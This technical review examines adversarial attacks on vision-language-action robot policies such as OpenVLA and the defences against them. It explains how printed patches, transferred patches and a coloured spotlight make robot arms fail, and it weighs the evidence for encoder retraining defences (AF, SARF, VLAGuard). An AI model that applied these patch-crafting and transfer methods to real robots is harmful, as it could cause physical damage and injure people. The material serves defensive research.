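# Model-based defences for embodied AI against adversarial attacks, and how they combine with physical defences

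## How robot models are attacked, and the two kinds of defence

Embodied AI senses its surroundings and acts in them through a real or simulated body. Examples include robot arms, household robots and indoor navigation agents, and the newer ones mostly run on neural networks. In an adversarial attack, someone carefully prepares a network's input to make its output badly wrong, while the scene looks normal, or only a little odd, to a person. An attack of this kind can make a photo-labelling program give a wrong label, and it may make a robot drop what it is holding or drive its arm into the table. The attacker can use a printed pattern or a lamp while the robot is working, or slip bad examples into the training data long before.

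A model-based defence changes the network's weights, training or internal computation. A physical defence acts on the scene, the sensors or the image before the network uses it. A hybrid defence combines parts of both kinds that depend on each other. What each kind can achieve depends on where an attack enters and how far its effects spread, so it helps to follow one camera frame through a robot.

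### One frame, and what happens after it

A robot's policy is the function that turns what the robot observes into its next actions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which build on a network pretrained on images and text. They take camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and output robot actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most published attacks and defences use one model, OpenVLA, as their main target. Researchers choose it largely because its developers released the weights.

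*OpenVLA* (2024) describes the path of a frame. The image comes in at 224 by 224 pixels. A visual encoder, made of two pretrained networks called DINOv2 and SigLIP, turns it into feature vectors, one for each small square of the image. (The field calls these squares "patches" too; they have nothing to do with adversarial patches.) A small network, the projector, converts the vectors into a form that the language model Llama 2 accepts alongside the words of the instruction. The language model then produces seven tokens: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for opening or closing it. Each token stands for one of 256 bins, which divide up the range of that movement in the training data. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the whole chain as

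$$y = f_{\text{act}}\big(f_{\text{llm}}([\,f_{\text{prj}}(f_{\text{v}}(x)),\ \text{tok}(c)\,])\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $c$ the instruction, $f_{\text{v}}$ the encoder, $f_{\text{prj}}$ the projector, $f_{\text{llm}}$ the language model, $f_{\text{act}}$ the action output and $y$ the resulting action. No step in the chain checks whether the image is plausible. If the encoder's vectors are wrong, everything to the left of them in the formula works from wrong vectors.

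The original OpenVLA needs about a third of a second for each action, which is slow for a robot. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) changed it to predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions, in one pass. Their version, OpenVLA-OFT, produces actions 26 times as fast and finishes more tasks. It can also use proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own joint positions and pose. In their simulated tests, the robot carried out all eight actions in a chunk before it used a new image, so one misleading image would determine eight actions.

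Then the loop closes. In simplified form,

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, \ell), \qquad x_{t+1} = T(x_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = C(x_{t+1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $\ell$ the instruction, $\pi$ the policy and $a_t$ its action; $x_t$ is the physical state of the scene, $T$ the physics that determines the next state and $C$ the cameras. Suppose an attacker alters a single frame and makes $a_5$ wrong. The arm ends up a few centimetres from where it should be, which changes $x_6$ and therefore $o_6$, and a camera on the wrist now points somewhere else. Every later input then differs from the undisturbed run. The problem is worse for policies that learn by copying demonstrations, as most VLA models do, because the further the arm strays, the fewer demonstrations resemble what the cameras show.

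A printed pattern that stays in the scene also affects the policy again each time it takes in a new image. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, conclude that the size of a pixel change is a poor proxy for risk in robots, and that tests should record outcomes such as path deviation and collisions. Feedback can also help the robot, since a clean image gives the policy a chance to correct itself, although the equations don't guarantee that it will.

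### LIBERO and the failure rate

Most of the evidence on VLA robustness comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study how robots learn one task after another, and attacks played no part in the design. Researchers now usually run four suites of ten tasks each:

- **Spatial:** every task is to put a bowl on a plate, but the scene holds two identical bowls and only their positions tell them apart.
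- **Object:** each task is to pick up and place a different object.
- **Goal:** the objects and the layout stay the same while the goal changes.
- **Long:** the tasks have many steps. These ten come from a larger fourth suite of 100 tasks in the original benchmark.

A program determines success by checking conditions on the final state, for instance that one object is inside another. The failure rate is the share of attempts in which the robot does not finish the task, and the success rate is the remainder. These rates give no partial credit and do not measure harm, so an arm that freezes and one that sweeps everything off the table each count as one failure.

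Interpreting any result on defences requires knowing how often the model succeeds without an attacker and how noisy the measurement is. Kim and colleagues report an average success rate of 76.5% for OpenVLA fine-tuned in the original way and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, so the older model fails in almost a quarter of attempts even with no attacker present. Evaluations commonly use ten attempts at each task, or 100 per suite. Near a success rate of 50%, chance alone can move the result for one suite by up to about ten points either way, so a four-point gain on one suite is weak evidence that a defence works.

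### The adversarial patch

An adversarial patch is a printable pattern optimised to make a model fail when it is in view. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the plainest formula:

$$v \oplus \delta = (1 - p) \odot v + p \odot \delta$$

The clean image is $v$ and the patch is $\delta$. The mask $p$ is 1 at pixels the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. So the patch replaces the image inside the mask and leaves the other pixels unchanged. Older attacks added faint noise to the whole image, which requires access to the robot's image stream. A patch can use any colours within a limited area, and the attacker needs only a printer and a short time near the robot.

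A pattern that works from only one exact angle is useless against a moving robot. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues addressed this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) with a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses the pattern that does the most damage on average over many random versions of a picture, with the pattern rotated, shrunk, shifted or dimmed. A pattern chosen this way tends to keep working when the viewpoint changes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, credits the method with opening up research on attacks that work on physical objects, including 3D-printed ones. Randomly rotating or rescaling the image before the model uses it is therefore a weak defence against a pattern already optimised for random rotation and scale.

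The masking formula also simplifies the physics by pasting a flat square on top of everything in the image. A real sticker on a table looks smaller from farther away and is hidden when the gripper passes over it. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) computes how a 25-centimetre square beneath an object the robot must handle would look to each of two cameras, accounting for perspective and for nearer objects that hide parts of the square.

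Their LIBERO tests included a patch with a random pattern as a control, which more studies ought to do. On FastWAM, the policy they used to optimise the patch, average success was 95.5% with no patch, 62.25% with the random patch and 32.5% with their strongest patch. About half of the drop therefore came from simply placing an unfamiliar coloured square under the object. On LaWAM, whose weights and behaviour were not used in the optimisation, the random patch lowered success by less than seven points, while one of the optimised patches lowered it from 99% to 41.75%. If a defence is tested without such a control, its gains may come from better handling of clutter.

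### What the attacker knows

*White-box* attackers have the model's weights, so they can calculate how each pixel of a patch affects the output and improve the patch accordingly. *Black-box* attackers, as *When Alignment Fails* (2025) defines them, observe only the model's outputs. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which tests both levels of access, black-box attackers submit images and instructions to the robot's model and get back the predicted actions.

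Much of real robotics probably falls between these two cases. A company fine-tunes a public model for its own robot and keeps the result private, so the attacker has only the public model. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) uses this threat model, in which the attacker optimises one patch on the public model and uses it against fine-tuned versions whose tasks and weights are unknown.

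Some attackers need even less access. The patch attack of Xu and colleagues requires the encoder's weights, but not the language model's weights or any knowledge of the robot's arm. *TAPDreamer* (2026) assumes a public visual encoder, knowledge of how the system prepares its images, and a few demonstration frames from one task. Many robot models share a handful of public encoders, so keeping the fine-tuned weights secret gives less protection than one might expect.

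Lu and colleagues optimised patches on public versions of OpenVLA and tested them on its descendant OpenVLA-OFT, without using the victim's weights. Against a victim trained on all four LIBERO suites, a patch optimised on a model already fine-tuned on simulated LIBERO tasks cut average success from 98.25% to 5.75%. A patch optimised on a model trained on real-world data cut it to 40.25%. (They label this second setting "physical", but the victim's attempts still ran in the simulator.) Victims fine-tuned separately on each suite held up better, with success falling from 97% to 43.5% in the first setting and 61.5% in the second. Transfer is strong, but it depends a good deal on how closely the attacker's model matches the victim's training.

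Lu and colleagues also offer an explanation. If the victim's features are roughly a linear function of the parent's, with matrix $A$, then a patch that moves the parent's features by $\Delta z$ moves the victim's by $\Delta g$, where

$$\lVert \Delta g \rVert_2 \ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\, \lVert \Delta z \rVert_2 - \varepsilon$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches any direction, and $\varepsilon$ bounds the error of the linear map. A large shift in the parent therefore forces a shift in the victim. In the paper's measurements, a linear map accounted for about 65% of the variance in the victim's features, which supports the general idea. But the inequality guarantees little if $A$ shrinks even one direction to almost nothing, because $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is then close to zero, so the success rates are better evidence than the theorem.

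An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attack is designed to get past a particular defence, and it may succeed even if that defence stops every earlier adversarial patch.

### Training against the worst case

The standard model-based response is adversarial training, and when it starts from an existing model the name is adversarial fine-tuning. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) states the goal as a problem with two nested parts. For a training set of $n$ examples it comes to this:

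$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i+\delta_i),\ y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ is the correct answer, which for a robot is the action in the demonstration. The loss $L$ measures how far the output of the model $f_{\theta}$, with weights $\theta$, is from $y_i$. The inner maximum is the largest loss that any disturbance $\delta_i$ in the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ can cause. The sum, divided by $n$, averages these worst-case losses over the training examples, and the outer minimisation finds the weights that make this average smallest. For patches, $x_i \oplus \delta_i$ replaces $x_i + \delta_i$.

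In practice, training alternates between searching for a $\delta$ that makes the loss high and taking an ordinary training step on the disturbed input with that $\delta$ held fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies the training step if the search has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition strictly holds for the networks in use, but the 2017 paper reports that the procedure works reliably anyway.

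Adversarial training gives poor protection against strong attacks if the inner search finds only weak ones. It also covers only the changes in $\mathcal{S}$, so training on faint noise does not specifically prepare a model for stickers, and a model trained on stickers may still fail when the attack uses a lamp. Lu and colleagues consider adversarial training of a whole large VLA model impractical, because it takes enormous amounts of data and computing and can harm ordinary performance. Xu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fine-tuning only the visual encoder.

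### Sorting the defences

The terms "physical" and "model-based" have a second meaning in the literature. Wang, Hu and Mu (2025), in *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, survey the safety of agents that find their way through unfamiliar places. They call an attack physical if it works through the surroundings, as patches and altered lighting do, and model-based if it exploits the model, for example with prompts that get past its safety rules or with triggers hidden during training. They use the same two labels for defences, calling a defence model-based if it counters model-based attacks.

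Their table lists six representative defences. Two are labelled only as physical: PatchZero, which finds a patch in the image and blanks it out, and NAPGuard, which detects patches drawn to look natural. Three are labelled only as model-based. Prompt-Based Aggregation detects malicious participants when many agents train a shared model without pooling their data, and the other two concern jailbreak prompts and backdoors in language-model planners. Embodied Active Defense, in which the agent moves to get another view of the scene, is the only one labelled as both.

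Giving Embodied Active Defense two labels does not fit the survey's own rule. It counters patches, which are a physical attack, so it should carry only the physical label. The second label makes sense only if one classifies the defence by its components, which are a change of viewpoint and a network trained to choose the new viewpoint.

Sorting defences by what they change is clearer, so this report uses "model-based" and "physical" in that sense from here on. This reclassifies some defences. Wang and colleagues discuss PatchGuard under physical defence because it counters patches, but it is model-based here because it changes the network's architecture. Each internal feature in its network depends on only a small area of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. The encoder fine-tuning of Xu and colleagues would also become model-based. The distinction matters in practice because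 a robot's owner who cannot retrain a closed model can still clean the robot's images, while a developer who ships only weights cannot control where the customer mounts the camera.

Other surveys classify the field differently. Li, Yin and colleagues sort defences by whether they work during training or during use. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 500 papers, sorts by the capability under attack, from perception up to agents with memory and tools. The security survey by Liu and colleagues sorts attacks by where the attacker first gets in. Of the 58 attacks it records, 29 involve perception and 29 involve the interface that issues actions, with some counted under both, while the defences concentrate on checking actions as the robot runs. These are counts of papers, so they are little guide to how often robots are attacked, but they do suggest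 that many defences act only after a bad command appears.

Such a check on actions works on the model's output without changing the model, so it is neither a physical nor a model-based defence as defined here. The output is still one of the places where a defender can intervene.

| Place | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | An operator clears unknown printed material from the work surface | Physical |
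| Sensor | Embodied Active Defense moves the camera to a new viewpoint | Physical, with a model-based part |
| Image | PatchZero finds the patch and blanks out its pixels | Physical |
| Encoder | Xu and colleagues fine-tune the visual encoder on patched images | Model-based |
| Whole policy | Adversarial training adjusts all the weights to keep actions correct on disturbed inputs | Model-based |
| Training data | Prompt-Based Aggregation detects malicious contributors to shared training | Model-based |
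| Action | A monitor blocks commands that exceed a speed or force limit | Neither |

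## Retraining the visual encoder on patched images

Retraining only the visual encoder is a form of adversarial training that takes relatively little compute, because the encoder is far smaller than the language model it feeds. Xu and colleagues tried it on OpenVLA in October 2025. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Zhang, Yin and colleagues added a constraint on which parts of the image the model attends to and reported far larger gains.

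Both methods leave the language model and the action output unchanged, and they add no computation once the robot is in use. Defences that inspect each image are slower. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, found that undefended OpenVLA took 265 milliseconds per decision. Adding PAD, which searches the image for a patch and blacks it out, raised this to 2,420 milliseconds, even after they had sped PAD up.

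### Matching features with and without the patch

Xu and colleagues generate the training patches with their own attack, the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA). An EDPA patch moves the image's feature vectors away from their clean values and changes how closely those vectors match the vectors for the words of the instruction. Undefended OpenVLA failed every attempt in all four LIBERO suites with such a patch in view. A patch made only from images of the Spatial tasks also caused total failure in the other three suites.

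The defence then solves this problem:

$$\min_{E}\ \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\alpha\,\lVert E(v)-E_0(v)\rVert_2^2+(1-\alpha)\,\lVert E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

Here $E_0$ is a frozen copy of the original encoder and $E$ is the copy being trained, both including the projector. The image $v$ is clean, and $v\oplus\delta$ is the same image with the current patch pasted in. The first term keeps the features of clean images close to those from the original encoder, because the language model's weights haven't changed and it works properly only with features like those. The second term pulls the features of the patched image towards those of the clean one. Xu and colleagues weight the two terms equally by setting $\alpha$ to 0.5.

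Unlike the min-max formula for adversarial training, this objective has no loss on the robot's actions. Its target is a feature vector, so the training needs no demonstrated actions and never has to run the language model. However, squared distance weights all image regions equally, so an error in an empty corner of the table counts as much as an equally large error on the gripper. The second term also trains the encoder to produce the features of whatever lies under the patch, which it can only infer from the surroundings. Xu and colleagues concede that the training could harm the encoder when a patch covers an important object.

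Training alternates between updating the patch and updating the encoder. The encoder is trained on every intermediate patch, including half-formed ones, and the patch restarts from random noise every 1,000 steps. The restarts stop the encoder from adapting to one pattern. They also limit each training patch to about 1,000 updates, whereas Xu and colleagues allow up to 50,000 when they make a patch for an attack. The encoder is therefore trained on many weak and middling patches, and perhaps on few as strong as those in the test.

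### How much it helps, suite by suite

The tests use EDPA and two older attacks that Taowen Wang and colleagues designed for OpenVLA in 2024. The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) pushes the robot's actions as far as possible from the correct ones. The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) disturbs the direction in which the arm moves. Unlike EDPA, both require access to the whole model's weights. Every patch is 50 by 50 pixels and covers about 5% of the image.

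The table gives failure rates in percent, before and after Xu and colleagues retrained the encoder. The averages are computed from their figures.

| Suite | No patch | Noise patch | EDPA | UPA | UADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 → 17.9 | 34.8 → 19.4 | 100 → 39.4 | 99.1 → 46.6 | 98.9 → 65.4 |
| Object | 12.0 → 17.3 | 39.2 → 16.0 | 100 → 58.6 | 92.1 → 43.9 | 92.5 → 58.8 |
| Goal | 26.9 → 22.8 | 37.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 73.9 | 98.9 → 68.3 | 98.6 → 91.6 |
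| Long | 48.1 → 49.0 | 74.9 → 50.2 | 100 → 91.2 | 99.6 → 86.7 | 99.6 → 97.4 |
| Average | 25.3 → 26.8 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 100 → 65.8 | 97.4 → 61.4 | 97.4 → 78.3 |

Each suite's figure is based on about 1,500 attempts, so differences of several points are not noise. The "before" column is also consistent with results from Zhu and colleagues, who ran the three attacks on undefended OpenVLA. The model succeeded in 3.3% of attempts under EDPA, 8.75% under UPA and none under UADA.

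Retraining protects the model well on Spatial tasks but very little on Long ones. Under EDPA, the retrained model keeps about 74% of its clean success rate on Spatial, half on Object, a third on Goal and 17% on Long. One likely reason is that longer tasks expose the model to the patch for more steps. Zhu and colleagues allow 220 steps for a Spatial task and 520 for a Long one, so small errors have more than twice as long to build up. Task length can't fully explain the differences, though, because Object and Goal tasks have almost the same limit (280 and 300 steps). Goal tasks differ from one another only in their instructions, so they may be more vulnerable to an attack that disrupts the match between image and words.

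Part of the gain has little to do with adversaries. A patch of plain noise raised the original model's failure rate by 21 points, and after retraining it raised it by less than one. That is a useful repair, but it accounts for roughly 20 points, and the whole improvement under EDPA is 34. The extra damage from optimising the pattern, beyond what noise does, shrank only from 53 points to 39. (Subtracting rates in this way is rough, since no failure rate can exceed 100%.)

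Retraining may raise failure on clean tasks, those with no patch, by more than the reported average. That average is 1.5 points in the paper's table and 1.6 in its text, but it includes an unexplained improvement of 4.1 points on Goal, while Spatial and Object get worse by 3.8 and 5.3. The improvement may come from an unusually high baseline. Xu and colleagues measured 26.9% clean failure on Goal for the original model, whereas both Lu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues give 20.8%. With either of the latter two groups' baseline figures, the average increase is between three and four points.

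Retraining on EDPA patches protects unevenly against the other two attacks. It works slightly better against UPA than against EDPA itself, but against UADA it cuts average failure by only 19 points, and on Long the robot still fails 97.4% of the time. UADA patches are optimised through the whole model, including the actions it outputs. Such a patch could cause failures with a fairly small change in the features if the language model is sensitive to that change, and a loss that measures only the size of the change would not distinguish it from a harmless change of the same size.

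The method may generalise less well than even this partial transfer suggests. Xu and colleagues observe that the patches from all three attacks look somewhat like a robot arm, and they suspect that OpenVLA's encoder has overfitted to the arm's appearance because the arm is in nearly every training image. If they are right, the retrained encoder may have learned to ignore patches that resemble an arm. A patch that looks different would be a harder test, and Lu and colleagues say that their own patch avoids imitating objects.

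### Did the attacker know about the retraining?

Xu and colleagues do not report making new patches against the retrained encoder. From their account, they may have made the patches once, on the original OpenVLA, and tested both versions of the model on them.

If that is what happened, 65.8% is a minimum for an attacker who has the new weights, because they can reuse the old patch if a new search finds nothing better.

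Part of the drop may have come simply from changing the encoder's weights, since a patch usually loses some force whenever the weights change. Xu and colleagues measured this effect in a separate test. EDPA patches made on the base version of OpenVLA, before its fine-tuning on LIBERO, caused about 75% failure in the fine-tuned versions, compared with 100% for patches made on those versions directly. Ordinary fine-tuning, with no patched images, therefore reduced the failure rate by about 25 points. The comparison is imperfect because ordinary fine-tuning can change the clean features, while the defence keeps them fixed. A proper control would have been an encoder retrained for just as long on clean images and noise patches, then tested with the same EDPA patches. Without one, it's hard to tell how much of the 34-point drop is learned resistance.

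### Attention drawn to the patch

Zhang and colleagues start from a different diagnosis. OpenVLA's language model produces each action by looking back over the image features and weighting them. For an action with query vector $q$, the weight on image region $i$ is

$$P_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

where $k_i$ is a key vector computed from the features of that region and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights add up to one, so attention on a patch comes at the expense of the gripper and the bowl. The exponential makes this lopsided. OpenVLA divides the image into 256 regions. If they all have the same score, each gets 0.4% of the attention, but if a single region's score rises by 6, that region gets 61%.

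This effect is called attention hijacking, and Xu and colleagues had already seen it in their attention maps. With a clean image, the words of the instruction attend mainly to the arm and the relevant objects, and adding a noise patch in the corner changes little. With an EDPA patch in the corner, most of the attention goes to the patch, in both the first and the last layer of the language model. EDPA has this effect even though its objective has no term for attention.

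Zhang and colleagues built Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD), an attack designed to draw the action tokens' attention to a printable patch while also disturbing the features. It requires access to the whole model's weights. AGSD and EDPA both raise undefended OpenVLA's failure rate to 100%, but on OpenVLA-OFT the average failure rate is 97.7% under AGSD and 64.8% under EDPA.

### SARF: a teacher that sees the clean image

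Their defence, Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning (SARF), uses two copies of the model. The teacher is frozen and receives the clean image. The student starts out identical and receives the patched image. Only the student's encoder changes, and training adjusts it until the student's internal state resembles the teacher's in three respects:

$$\mathcal{L}=0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}+1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}$$

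The feature loss covers the same ground as the loss of Xu and colleagues. For $N$ image regions with student features $z_i^S$ and teacher features $z_i^T$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(z_i^S,z_i^T)$$

It compares only the directions of the vectors and ignores their lengths.

The attention loss carries the most weight. For each action token $q$ and each attention head $h$ (one of the parallel copies of the weighting step), it compares the student's distribution of attention over the image with the teacher's:

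$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}=\frac{1}{H|Q|}\sum_{h,q} D_{\text{JS}}\big(P_T^{(h,q)}\,\|\,P_S^{(h,q)}\big)$$

$H$ is the number of heads and $|Q|$ the number of action tokens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, when they do not overlap. The loss is therefore large when the student's actions depend on the patch and the teacher's depend on the bowl.

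The geometric loss concerns relations within one image. Let $G_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the features of regions $i$ and $j$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\,(G_{ij}^S-G_{ij}^T)^2}{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}+\epsilon},\qquad M_{ij}=(m_i m_j)^2$$

where $m_i$ is the strongest attention that any word of the instruction gives to region $i$ in the teacher, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Squaring the product makes the selection steep. If two regions get half as much attention as another pair, their relation counts one sixteenth as much. The rim and base of the bowl named in the instruction thus weigh heavily, and two squares of bare table hardly count.

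Zhang and colleagues state that SARF uses the same data budget as the encoder fine-tuning of Xu and colleagues, which they abbreviate as AF. The two methods differ in computing needs, because SARF must run the frozen language model during training to get the attention of the action tokens, and AF does not.

### The reported gains

These are average failure rates over the four suites, in percent, from the tests by Zhang and colleagues:

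| Condition | No defence | AF | SARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.2 | 26.8 | 23.5 |
| Noise patch | 49.5 | 27.2 | 24.6 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 | 26.0 |
| UADA | 97.3 | 78.3 | 26.8 |
| EDPA | 100 | 65.8 | 27.4 |
| AGSD | 100 | 96.6 | 28.6 |

If these figures are right, SARF has nearly solved the problem for patches of this size on OpenVLA. Overall, the failure rate under every attack stays within about five points of the clean rate, and SARF barely changes the clean rate. Under AGSD, the SARF model fails 17.0% of attempts on Spatial, 14.2% on Object, 26.5% on Goal and 56.8% on Long, where the gap from the clean rate is widest, at ten points.

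The AGSD row includes an adaptive test. Zhang and colleagues froze the SARF model and optimised a new AGSD patch against it with full access to its weights, which is more than Xu and colleagues report doing. However, they kept the old objective of drawing attention to the patch, which SARF trains the model to resist. An attacker who knew about SARF would have good reason to try a different objective, such as optimising the actions directly, as UADA does. Zhang and colleagues mention re-optimising only AGSD, so their UADA and EDPA results are weaker evidence.

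The comparison with AF also needs care, because AF and SARF may have faced different patches in different positions. All 20 of AF's suite averages without AGSD, from the clean runs to EDPA, match those of Xu and colleagues to the tenth of a point, although nearly all the error margins differ. Independent reruns would not agree that closely, so the AF averages appear to come from the earlier paper, while the "no defence" column is mostly new. The 38-point gap between AF and SARF under EDPA therefore isn't a matched comparison.

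The AGSD result for AF has no counterpart in the earlier paper. Average failure is 96.6%, barely better than with no defence. Zhang and colleagues describe making a new patch only for the SARF model. If they tested AF against a patch made on the original OpenVLA, the attack defeated AF without using any knowledge of it.

### Is attention the cause or a symptom?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stabilising the model's attention works far better than broadly aligning its representations. They base this mainly on an ablation on the Spatial suite, in which they trained SARF without some of its losses. Without the attention loss, failure under AGSD rises from 17.0% to 87.5%, close to AF's 90.2%. Without the geometric loss, it rises to 35.8%. Removing the feature loss raises failure under attack to 37.2% and clean failure from 14.4% to 31.6%, so that loss mainly preserves ordinary performance.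 The attention loss is not enough on its own, since training with it alone gives 54.4% failure under attack and 34.7% on clean images.

This is decent evidence that the attention loss matters against AGSD. But AGSD targets attention, and the ablation has no results for EDPA or UADA, which do not target it. Strangely, the model trained without the attention loss fails 44.6% of the time with a plain noise patch in view, which is worse than the undefended model's 35.8%. AF, which also has no attention loss, fails 19.4% of the time under the same condition. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

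Results from another attack suggest otherwise. The patch of Lu and colleagues also draws attention to itself, and they tested how well it transfers to OpenVLA-OFT when each part of its objective is removed. Removing the attention term raised the robot's success rate only from 61.5% to 62.5%, while removing the part that displaces the features raised it to 85.75%. Shifted attention may be largely a consequence of shifted features, at least for patches that transfer between models, which would fit the attention maps for EDPA. SARF's attention loss would still be useful, because it gives the encoder information that AF lacks about which feature errors matter to the actions.

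### On a real arm

Zhang and colleagues also printed an AGSD patch and placed it in front of a PiPER tabletop arm. They ran 100 trials of each task in each condition, varying the positions of the camera and objects. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | No patch, no defence | Patch, no defence | Patch, AF | Patch, SARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 79 | 32 | 51 | 74 |
| Open a drawer | 71 | 23 | 42 | 63 |
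| Stack | 66 | 14 | 29 | 58 |
| Average | 72.0 | 23.0 | 40.7 | 65.0 |

SARF recovers 42 of the 49 points lost to the patch, a difference too large to be chance over 300 trials. AF recovers 18, more than its simulation results would suggest. Real printing, lighting and camera angles seem to weaken the patch somewhat, since even the undefended robot succeeds in nearly a quarter of trials.

All the defences were tested against the same printed patch, so the test was not adaptive. The table has no success rate for a harmless printed square, so it is unclear how much of the initial drop in success was due to clutter. There is also no figure for the SARF model on the real arm without a patch, so only simulation results support the claim that SARF barely lowers success on clean tasks.

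### VLAGuard is not a replication

A second paper from August 2026, *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026), appears to confirm these results. It describes an attack that draws attention to a printed patch and a teacher–student defence that retrains only the encoder. The defence reduces the average failure rate under the attack from 100% to 25.9%. In 2,000 trials across five tasks on a PiPER arm, it raises the success rate from 23.0% to 67.4%.

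The paper's two authors are also listed first on the SARF paper, in reverse order. Their attack is AGSD with an added term that makes the pattern smoother. The defence keeps SARF's three losses, with the same weights, and adds a fourth that compares how attention moves from one frame to the next in teacher and student, over windows of four frames. This loss is meant to stop attention from staying on a patch once it has landed there. Removing it raises the failure rate from 25.9% to 28.6%, which is exactly SARF's average, so the new loss lowers the failure rate by perhaps three percentage points.

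Some of the data are unreliable. One table gives the AF model's failure rates under EDPA as 99.8% on Object and 54.0% on Long, but Xu and colleagues measured 58.6% and 91.2%. Someone probably copied the wrong cells, because the SARF paper's table has 99.8% as AF's result on Object under AGSD and 54.0% as SARF's result on Long under EDPA. The ablation results also conflict. Zhang and colleagues report 87.5% failure without the attention loss for the Spatial suite alone, while Yin and Zhang list the same figure, with the same margin of error, alongside an average over all four suites.

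*VLAGuard* adds two physical tasks, sorting cubes and pouring liquid, and reports its failures openly. The defended robot still fails when its own arm completely hides the target, and retraining the encoder cannot fix this because the camera doesn't see the target. However, the paper provides very little confirmation of SARF.

### Unseen attacks and other models

This kind of training risks teaching the encoder to resist little beyond the patches it was trained on, and AF's results bear this out. AF's gain is 36 points against UPA, 19 against UADA and about three against AGSD. An operator who installed AF in late 2025 would have had little protection from AGSD when it was published ten months later.

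SARF's results are evidence against this worry, since failure stays low under attacks with quite different objectives. Still, the same laboratory chose all the attacks and ran all the tests, and the patches in simulation were all about the same size. Neither encoder defence has results against the attack of Lu and colleagues, an obvious candidate because it was already public and also exploits attention. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) present a newer attack that needs even less access. They optimise a patch on the public vision-language model from which a robot's policy is derived, without using any robot model. They find that the attack is less effective when fine-tuning has moved the robot's internal features far from those of the public model. AF and SARF both deliberately keep clean features close to the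 original, so they would not benefit from that drift, although they might still resist the patch itself.

Yin and Zhang raise the possibility of a subtler patch that imitates an object named in the instruction. SARF's attention loss would give limited help against such a patch, because when the instruction mentions a bowl, the model should attend to anything that looks like one, including a convincing picture. They also warn that tying the student to the teacher's features could worsen the student's performance in surroundings the teacher never saw. The clean results would not reveal this loss because they come from the standard LIBERO suites.

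Both groups retrained only OpenVLA, so there is no direct evidence of how well retraining would work on other architectures. Xu and colleagues chose OpenVLA because it was the weakest of their three models under EDPA, but the attack also raises the average failure rate from about 3% to 65% on OpenVLA-OFT and from 15% to 46% on π0, a policy that generates continuous movements instead of action tokens. Both of these models also use a moving wrist camera, while the published defences have dealt only with a single fixed view.

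AF should be easier than SARF to carry over to other policies, because its loss involves only the encoder. SARF depends on attention from action tokens to the image, and Zhang and colleagues say that someone would first have to find the equivalent pathway in a policy like π0. The closest thing to a test on OpenVLA-OFT is a baseline in *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of delayed recovery, but it trains small additions throughout the backbone, so it doesn't test encoder retraining. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) describes another model-based method, which intervenes in the model's internal representations while the robot runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

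## Training the policy on disturbed light, sensors and instructions

Like printed patches, a coloured lamp, a shaking camera or a few extra words in the instruction can make a robot fail. The usual response is to include such disturbances in the policy's training data, which takes little effort and often seems to work very well. However, in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found that after training on altered colours, their robot no longer failed under a spotlight but could no longer tell a red ball from a blue one.

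### A spotlight in the workspace

The attacker in the study can put a lamp near the robot but has no access to the model's weights or training data. The lamp points at the centre of the workspace, and its settings stay the same throughout the task. A search program called FLARE tries different colours, brightnesses and positions in a simulator, and favours those that push the arm far from its normal path and make the task fail.

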